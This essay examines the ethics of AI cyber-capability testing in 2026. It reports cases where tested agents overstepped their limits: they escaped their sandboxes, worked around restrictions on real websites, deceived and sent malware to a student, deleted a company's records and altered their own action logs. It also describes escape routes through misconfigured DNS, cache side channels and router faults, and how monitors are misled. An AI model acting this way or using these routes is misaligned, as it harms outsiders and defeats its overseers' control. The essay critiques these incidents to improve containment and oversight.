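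Volunteers can answer that last question. In *Bounded Reasoning* (2026), people played a 40-round cyber defence game against an AI on a made-up network of six points. An ethics board judged the study minimal risk, and the players gave informed consent. The researchers acknowledge that results from such a game may not apply widely outside the laboratory. Players also expect an attack, while a maintainer reading an ordinary bug fix may not.

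Evaluators could get closer to real conditions by recruiting maintainers who agree to receive a hostile patch at some point in the next six months, on a private copy of their project. The maintainers wouldn't know which patch was the test, and nobody else could download the code. Maintainers who expect a test might be more careful than usual, which would make the agent look less persuasive than it is. A private copy would also protect bystanders such as Sinan Can Demir, the student who raised the alarm in July, but keeping them out would remove a defence that worked in the real attack.

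Organisations can also let agents attack their own networks, as the university in Lin and colleagues' study did. Such a test uses real machines, but the defenders usually know about it, and one network may not be typical. The security company Sophos warns that an agent testing a company's own systems "may go after your suppliers without their permission or yours", so the test still needs firm limits on where the agent can connect.

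None of these methods reproduces the whole internet, but a list of approved download sites and a few replicas would probably have been enough for AISI to find out how well seven models could get through two simulated networks.

Nobody can get consent from everyone online, but that is a better reason to keep strangers out of a test than to include them without asking. In a smaller case from February 2026, an OpenClaw agent proposed a change to Matplotlib, a popular program for drawing charts, and a maintainer closed the proposal under the project's policy on AI contributions. The agent then published a blog post attacking him. Its operator reportedly wanted to see whether an agent could contribute usefully to open-source software. Developments Today's *An AI Experiment Crossed Into Real Harm* accepts that this was a reasonable question but argues that it didn't justify an uncontrolled experiment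 on people who hadn't agreed to take part.

### Research on people when an agent makes the contact

If a researcher had written to the maintainer of myNetwork under a false name to see whether they would accept malware, the maintainer would clearly have been a research subject. In July, an AI agent wrote the messages instead, and nobody at AISI had planned them. The American Common Rule doesn't bind a British institute, but its definitions are useful for examining this difference.

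The rule covers people with whom a researcher interacts to get data, and it describes interaction as communication or contact between investigator and subject. An agent that AISI started, equipped and paid for is better understood as AISI's instrument, although a literal reading of the rule might exclude the agent's contact with people. Researchers have long used postal questionnaires and automated phone calls, and the research is still considered theirs. Similarly, the Indiana team would still have needed review if a program had chosen the wording of its phishing emails.

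The harder problem is that AISI was studying the models and had no question about maintainers or students that their replies could answer. A board could reasonably conclude that these people were not human subjects while the test was running. The Minnesota board used a similar argument, but it was weaker there because the researchers had set out to learn how maintainers would respond.

The answer is less clear for the later analysis. The researchers who read the original transcripts were still mainly studying the model, but they were now using identifiable information about the two developers in their research.

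The answer would also change if evaluators reused the same set-up. If they know an agent may write to strangers and leave the connection open to see what it does, the contact becomes part of the experiment. The strangers' replies would then help answer a research question, such as how convincing the agent is. An ethics board should treat those people as subjects even if nobody can name them in advance.

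### The AISI test under research-ethics rules

If AISI had taken its plan to an ethics board before July and asked it to waive consent for anyone the agents might contact, the request would probably have failed under the Common Rule's five conditions.

| Condition for a waiver | The AISI test |
|---|---|
| No more than minimal risk | Not met. Nothing fixed what an agent could send, and one agent sent working malware |
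| Research not practicable without the waiver | Not met. AISI could have run the ranges without involving outsiders |
| Identifiable information needed in that form | Not met. Testing the models didn't require real developers' details |
| No adverse effect on rights and welfare | Not met. The agent deceived people and tried to get their credentials |
| Relevant information given afterwards, where appropriate | Largely met. AISI and GitHub notified the users the agents had contacted |

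AISI could contest the first judgement, because a board must assess risk in advance and before July nobody at the institute expected an agent to send malware to a stranger. But a board can't call a risk minimal when nobody has set a limit on it. The Indiana researchers could show their board exactly what each student would receive, whereas AISI could not have described the worst message an agent might send.

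AISI does better under the Menlo principles, especially on openness. It published a technical report that included the prompt, while Schneier pointed out in August that OpenAI and Anthropic hadn't let readers see theirs. This counts in AISI's favour under the Menlo principle of respect for law and public interest, although its agents broke GitHub's terms of service.

AISI did less well on the other principles. It fell short on respect for persons because it had made no arrangements to protect the developers its agents might find. It also fell short on beneficence. Stopping the test quickly once it noticed the problem limited the harm but didn't make up for leaving its agents free to post on public sites.

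The design of AISI's test made open-source developers likely targets because their work is public and they accept contributions from strangers, though nobody at AISI singled them out. They bore a risk so that AISI could learn about models made by wealthy companies, which is hard to reconcile with the principle of justice. The AI Incident Database lists software developers, open-source maintainers and GitHub users as allegedly harmed, although AISI maintains that its test caused no real-world harm.

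### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

A year earlier, another experiment had used AI to influence people who hadn't agreed to take part, and in that case the contact was intentional. Researchers at the University of Zurich tested whether AI could change people's minds on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Over about four months from November 2024, their accounts posted more than 1,700 comments written by AI.

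The accounts didn't disclose that they were using AI, although the forum's rules required them to. Some claimed personal experiences that would give their arguments more weight. One posed as a rape survivor, and another as a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. For some comments, a language model first guessed the user's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts to tailor the reply.

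The researchers told the forum's moderators after collecting the data, and the moderators told the users in April 2025. Many users were angry. The researchers replied that asking for consent would have spoiled the experiment, and that they had read every comment before posting it to make sure it wasn't harmful. They also thought the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rule, because others could use the same methods to manipulate elections.

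The moderators answered that people hadn't come to the forum to be experimented on. They pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion with material from the same forum without deceiving its users. That method can't show how a conversation develops once a person replies, but it can show how persuasive AI arguments are compared with human ones.

A university ethics committee had advised the researchers beforehand to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. After the complaints, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and planned a stricter review process, and the researchers decided not to publish their results.

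The Zurich researchers' intentions are harder to defend than AISI's, because they chose to deceive people and continued for months. They had to deceive users to get their result, while the deception of Demir gave AISI nothing it had planned to measure. But the Zurich researchers had much more control. They could reject a dangerous comment, and none of their comments contained malware. No one at AISI read the agent's messages before they went out, because AISI had not planned for it to contact the public. An evaluator therefore can't defend a test only by pointing out that nobody meant to contact the public.

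### Notice, explanation, repair and compensation

A tester should tell the people harmed by a test as soon as it knows enough to help them protect themselves. A company needs to change a stolen password immediately, even if the investigation will take months. In its first three cases, Anthropic took a weekend to contact the organisations after finding the attacks. That is fairly quick for an investigation, but someone with a stolen credential can do a lot of damage in that time.

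Testers also have to notify the right people. OpenAI promised to notify the owners of the services where its agents had used exposed credentials. The people whose accounts the agents entered also need to know, and a tester shouldn't assume that the service will tell them. AISI had to inform both outsiders and the models' developers, so it had to decide whom to tell first. OpenAI says it heard from AISI on 3 August, six days after the alert. That delay matters less than any delay in telling the outside developers to whom the agent had sent malware.

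Anthropic had still not reached one of the three organisations when it published its account. Waiting might have delayed a warning that led others to check their own tests, and Anthropic left out the organisations' names. This was a reasonable compromise, provided the company kept trying to reach the remaining organisation.

Affected people are also owed an explanation of what the agent copied, changed or left behind, in more detail than the public needs. Irregular wrote that it had no evidence of any breach of a customer's systems, but its customers were the AI companies, so the company whose database Claude entered would learn nothing useful from the statement. Alan Woodward, the computer scientist who criticised Irregular's account, told The Record that the statement was probably true as intended but that its placement could mislead.

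Testers can explain an attack only if they have reliable records. Because the agent in AISI's test rewrote its public changes, Lowenstein Sandler advises organisations to consider logs that an agent can't alter. Outside investigators can help, but the review by METR (2026) didn't cover OpenAI's response, so Hugging Face couldn't rely on it for a full account.

The duty to repair the damage shouldn't depend on first settling who was to blame. Happe and colleagues discuss the philosopher Luciano Floridi's theory that everyone who helped cause a harm is by default fully responsible for it, whatever they intended. This seems too harsh as a theory of blame, because it could blame someone who took every precaution. It works better as a rule about repair. The company with the shared name could then ask either Anthropic or Irregular to help restore its records, and the two firms could argue about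 the cost later.

The remedy should suit the person harmed. OpenAI worked with Hugging Face on the investigation and gave it access to models for cyber defence, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, publicly thanked OpenAI. A small business without security staff would need someone to do this work for it. Demir's computer needed no repair, but the public exchange that cast doubt on his warning might need correcting. If he wanted, AISI could at least post a correction beside it confirming that he had been right.

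In their first disclosures, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI described notices and repairs but mentioned no payments to the people and organisations affected. Testers have a moral reason to pay even if a court would not make them, because they chose the risk and benefit from the results, while the victims had no say. In Britain, companies that sponsor drug trials commonly promise to compensate injured volunteers without requiring proof of negligence, and people who never volunteered have at least as good a claim.

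Such a promise can be cheap. At Anthropic's first rate, 10,000 runs would produce 0.43 harmful runs on average. If each harmful run cost an outsider $30,000, the tester would need to set aside about $12,800, or $1.28 per run. At AISI's rate of 21%, the promise would cost about $6,300 per run, which would give a tester a strong reason to close the connection.

Paying people after an uninvited attack wouldn't make it consensual, especially if they would have refused money beforehand to let an agent deceive them. Demir told Reuters, in an interview reprinted by Carrier Management, that AI developers "need to understand it better, rather than improving it further". His support for more caution and understanding doesn't mean he would have volunteered for the test.

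## How testing practice changed from August to December 2026

After the summer's incidents, AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests, and Irregular disabled the scenario whose fictional company shared a name with a real one. Anthropic stopped outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and has since allowed them to resume, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*.

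Testers had little shared guidance on containment. In July, an international network of government AI institutes had issued a best-practice document for evaluations, but NAAIMES (2026), as the network is called, left the configuration of agents' sandboxes to other publications. Each organisation therefore made its own changes, and some have finished more of them than others:

| Organisation | What it has done | What it has promised or not finished | Earlier failure |
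|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Restricted internet access, added real-time monitoring, reassessed its test designs | Later phases of its security work, best practice agreed with industry | Agents had open internet access by default, and no one watched them live |
| Anthropic | Added monitors that block actions, set requirements for outside partners | Monitors that biased reasoning can't mislead | Nobody checked Irregular's connection or read the records in time |
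| OpenAI | Cut training off from the live internet, extended its monitoring | A review of third-party testing, announced on 4 August | Agents escaped through Artifactory, and no monitor read their reasoning |
| Irregular | Disabled the affected test, reviewed its logs | A white paper, clearer agreements with customers, name checks before each run | An open connection and a fictional name that matched a real one |

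AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, describes its three changes as the first phase of the work. The National Cyber Security Centre helped with them. AISI then resumed most of its evaluations. On 12 October, it published a paper on the technical practices it thinks AI developers most urgently need and how it will work with industry to develop them. AISI can't make companies follow the paper's advice.

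### Closing the network

AISI's staff must now justify internet access instead of granting it by default. A stricter version of this rule is a default-deny network, which blocks every connection except those to a list of permitted addresses. If an agent needs a password-cracking program, the testers add the download site to the list. If the agent then tries to register with an email provider or log in to the systems of a company it found in a search, the connection fails. This is a major advantage over written instructions, because the block works whatever the agent believes about the company.

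A list of permitted sites can't stop an agent from misusing a site on it, which is a serious gap if the site is GitHub. The equipment that enforces the list can also have flaws. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that on 20 September an OpenAI model reached the web through a misconfigured DNS server. DNS servers look up the numerical address behind a web name, and a closed network often has one so that its machines can find each other.

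OpenAI paused its most advanced training until 1 October. After the Hugging Face attack, it had reduced the connections its models might use to reach the internet, but kept some to services for logging, measurement and checking identities. It then told AI agents to look for ways to reach the internet through these services. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found flaws giving limited access in almost every one.

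Some agents also broke out of the virtual machines meant to contain them. Others found a way to communicate between isolated machines by manipulating a processor's cache, a small store of recently used data. One agent could change what the cache held, and another could detect the change by timing how long its own data took to load. OpenAI patched the flaws it found and added checks for hidden communication. It says its monitors currently catch every attempt to get around its security, but acknowledges that stronger models may find unknown weaknesses.

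OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and agents that need to practise browsing use a stored copy of web pages. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, the company also considers the live internet unnecessary for "most evaluation". This weakens the argument that hacking tests need an open connection to be realistic, though "most" leaves room for exceptions. An agent can read a program's manual on a stored page but can't learn from it how a real website would respond to an attack.

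Irregular has been less willing to give up internet access during tests. In its August account, it called controlled access "at times critical" and did not commit to running every test offline. It left to its white paper the question of when to allow access.

Diario TI's *Proponen evaluar agentes de IA* summarises Ava Callegari's proposal to test AI agents in stages. Testers would start with simulated networks and copies of real services, then let agents reach approved destinations that hold decoy data. They would connect agents to outside systems only in exceptional cases, with a list of destinations and a person's approval. This would keep some realism, but the last stage should also require permission from the destination's owner.

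### Watching the agents live

A live monitor checks an agent's actions during the run and can block one before it takes effect. In July, general security software alerted AISI to unusual traffic three days after the unsanctioned behaviour began. AISI's new policy is to block out-of-scope actions as they happen. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, warned in Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that detection "after the fact of an incident will not be enough".

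Anthropic tested monitors on its own incidents and found that live monitors did better than monitors that read the records afterwards, which Mythos 5's biased reasoning could mislead. The filters that block dangerous autonomous actions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming product, would have stopped two of the three attacks it examined. These results are encouraging for live monitoring, but Anthropic already knew what the attacks looked like, and future attacks may be different.

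False alarms make monitoring difficult in practice. Suppose a contractor runs 5,000 simulations of 300 actions each, or 1.5 million actions. If the monitor wrongly flags one harmless action in a thousand, staff would get 1,500 false alarms, or about 21 an hour over a 72-hour job. The monitor could block every flagged action without asking anyone, but this would spoil many legitimate runs. In an offline test, checking only where the agent connects would avoid most of these alarms.

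OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company now monitors all internal deployments in which models use tools. It also warns that a monitor has less evidence when a model intends to cheat but doesn't say so in its written reasoning. The monitor may then have to infer the model's purpose from actions that look harmless individually, such as opening an account, looking up a developer and fixing a bug.

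### Checks before a run, and when to stop

Testers can use a written scope to tell the agent what it may attack, and they and the client can check the test against it. AISI's September experiment showed that one added sentence could prevent most, but not all, attacks on outsiders. Irregular also plans to document each test's set-up and assumptions and agree them with the customer, which would address its misunderstanding with Anthropic about the internet connection.

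Both parties can agree on a contract and still be mistaken about how the test machines are set up. *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary in SC Media, argues that contracts should also cover the evaluator's infrastructure. It proposes that every test leave a record of which version ran, how it was configured and who approved it. An evaluator that found a fault three months later could then tell each client which runs were affected. Such records would have helped Anthropic, which missed a set of runs in its first search because it didn't know they had been connected. Although the records can't prevent an attack, they can shorten the time before its victims hear about it.

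Testers can also check that a task is solvable by having someone follow the intended solution from beginning to end, using the same prompt and network as the agent. At AISI, this would have revealed that the prompt put the intended way into the range out of scope. But a solvable task may still be too hard for a particular model, and some tests deliberately have no known solution. Anthropic's pre-release testing now includes one of these, a misconfigured exercise whose only solution lies outside the permitted scope. The exercise tests whether the model will stop, so it has to be sealed.

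Irregular's plan to recheck invented names before every run would catch a website registered after the scenario was written, but not every confusion between names. In one run, a model went to a site whose name was only somewhat similar to the fictional company's and found publicly posted credentials. Testers could give the fictional company a reserved address, such as one ending in ".invalid", but an agent with a search engine could still look up the company's name and find a business that resembles it.

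Stop conditions are events that end a run, such as contact with an outside address or the discovery of real customer data. They work best when software enforces them, because staff may be slow to end a run, as California alleges OpenAI's staff were in September. Even an automatic stop can't recall a message or restore a deleted record, so testers need to choose conditions that trigger early. Stopping a run when the agent first opens an outside account would be much safer than waiting until it sends someone a file.

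In August, OpenAI announced a review covering stop conditions, how it decides on requests for internet access or lower safeguards, and how testers should handle credentials and report incidents. It also promised to bring together government institutes, independent evaluators and other AI companies. The announcement listed the right topics but set no rules, such as when OpenAI would refuse a request for internet access.

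### False tips and other website incidents

On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed a different set of problems in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). During evaluations and ordinary internal use, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

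In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, as Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The tip went to spam. Detecting and reporting the incident took two months, which the police called "unacceptable". Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal, which seems right in this case. But a more convincing tip could have taken up detectives' time or directed suspicion at an innocent person, and nobody at Anthropic would have known to withdraw it.

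Sending a false tip requires no hacking. It only requires filling in a web form, which even Haiku, the smallest of Anthropic's main types of model, can easily do. A filter that looks for malware would be unlikely to block the form. Anthropic's new requirements for outside partners wouldn't have applied either, because they cover pre-release models running without cyber safeguards, and Haiku 4.5 had been on the market for months.

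Fixes limited to hacking tests are too narrow, because any test that gives an agent a browser or an email account can affect people outside the test. OpenAI's September escape happened during training, not in a hacking test. Models that work around restrictions on a government website have the same underlying fault as models that leave a cyber range, although the consequences are usually milder.

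Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations, whatever their subject, which is a broader measure than its earlier ones. But some of the incidents happened during ordinary internal use, where employees may need Claude to work with live websites. Disconnecting it would often prevent that work, so monitoring and the model's own restraint still matter there.

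### Independent reviewers at Anthropic and OpenAI

Both companies have also given outside researchers more regular access. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. The company compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

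OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which names four organisations: METR; Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models; and Transluce and Goodfire, which study how models work internally. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

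METR's review of the Hugging Face attack was short and didn't cover OpenAI's response. These arrangements could correct that weakness. Reviewers who are already in place can ask about warning signs before an incident happens. OpenAI's staff had such signs in May and June and misjudged them.

The comparison with bank examiners is limited because their powers come from the law and a bank can't send them away, while METR's access comes from an agreement with the company it examines. Six people also can't be expected to read every run. Neither arrangement gives the people a model has attacked a right to see what the reviewers find.

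### Pre-release testing by governments

A US executive order in June directed federal agencies to arrange voluntary testing of advanced models before release. On 4 August, the White House previewed a framework for this testing to Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies. CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more 'unsanctioned' model hacks* cites reports that the administration did not plan to publish the framework. The Space Lab's *Trump's White House Is Testing OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google* (2026), a less reliable source, adds that officials had not explained the methods, the measures or how they would report results.

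Outsiders therefore can't judge whether the tests are well contained. The framework is meant to measure how dangerous a model is, and a government could do that thoroughly while taking too little care to protect third parties, as AISI did in July.

In June, officials also told CAISI, the American testing institute, to stop issuing its assessments while agencies implemented the order, according to people quoted in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The restriction either had exceptions or had ended by July, when CAISI and AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

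AISI publishes more but has less control over what it tests. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that it has no legal power to make companies share their models. In September, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American officials had tested them (ITPro, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reported that Britain regained access in October. AISI can recommend safer testing to the companies, but it depends on their cooperation and has no authority to inspect how they test.

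### Whether anyone must report a harmful test

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law covers four kinds of incident:

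1. Someone steals, changes or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk causes harm. The law defines such a risk by its scale, roughly more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage from a single incident.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception don't count.

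Most of the 2026 attacks fall outside this list. Claude deleted a real company's records, but nobody was hurt and the damage was far less than $1 billion. Mythos 5 deceived Sinan Can Demir, the student who exposed its malware, but the fourth category applies only when a model deceives its developer.

OpenAI's July test is the closest case. Its agents got around their isolation, and some tried to alter the records of their actions. ExploitGym was designed to measure exploitation of software flaws, not to provoke deception of OpenAI, so the exception for tests might not apply. But OpenAI could dispute whether the agents had deceived it in the legal sense, or whether the attack showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

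New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) explains that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The 72-hour deadline would help only if an incident was serious enough to require a report.

Both laws are aimed at developers, so Irregular, which built the faulty environment but doesn't develop frontier models, would have no duty to report under them. Neither would AISI. The reports go to the state, and neither law gives the company whose database Claude entered a right to be told. California also keeps individual reports out of its public records. A harmful test can therefore go unreported under these laws, although data breach or other rules may apply.

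Britain may go further by extending its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to cover reports of serious AI incidents and near misses. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced amendments to do this in October, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. The attack on myNetwork would be an obvious near miss, since a student's warning stopped it. The government hasn't settled many of the details, and the reporting duty would be much less useful for cybersecurity tests if it left out evaluators and the government's own institute. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* reports that ministers also plan to examine how to support people affected by incidents involving AI agents.

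### AISI's December test

On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on the institute's most demanding test so far. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the simulated research network in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical problem cut its twelfth short. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run.

As in July, the cyber safeguards were off and the runs were long. GPT-6 Astra's runs took a median of 42.6 hours. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no planted route to the target, so nobody could be sure beforehand that the task could be solved. In AISI's September simulations, GPT-6 Astra had also tried to attack outside projects.

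This time, AISI kept internet access off throughout the test, so an agent that got stuck inside the range could not go online and deceive a developer. AISI also monitored the models' actions separately to keep them within the test's limits, according to CursDeGuvernare's Romanian report *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*.

AISI still made a mistake in the set-up. The agents were supposed to break into the range's outer machines before reaching its protected internal services. But according to Help Net Security, a misconfigured router let them make their connections appear to come from inside the range, so they could contact those services directly from their starting machine. They skipped a stage of the attack this way, though they still had no passwords.

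The error occurred even though AISI had spent five months designing the range with expert help, which is a good reason not to rely on a single barrier, even a carefully checked one.

The mistake affected the result. The runs show what the models can do once they can reach a company's internal systems, but they are weaker evidence about whether the models could get that far unaided. According to Mathur, AISI plans to strengthen the isolation between parts of the network and test the models from one starting position outside the network and one inside it.
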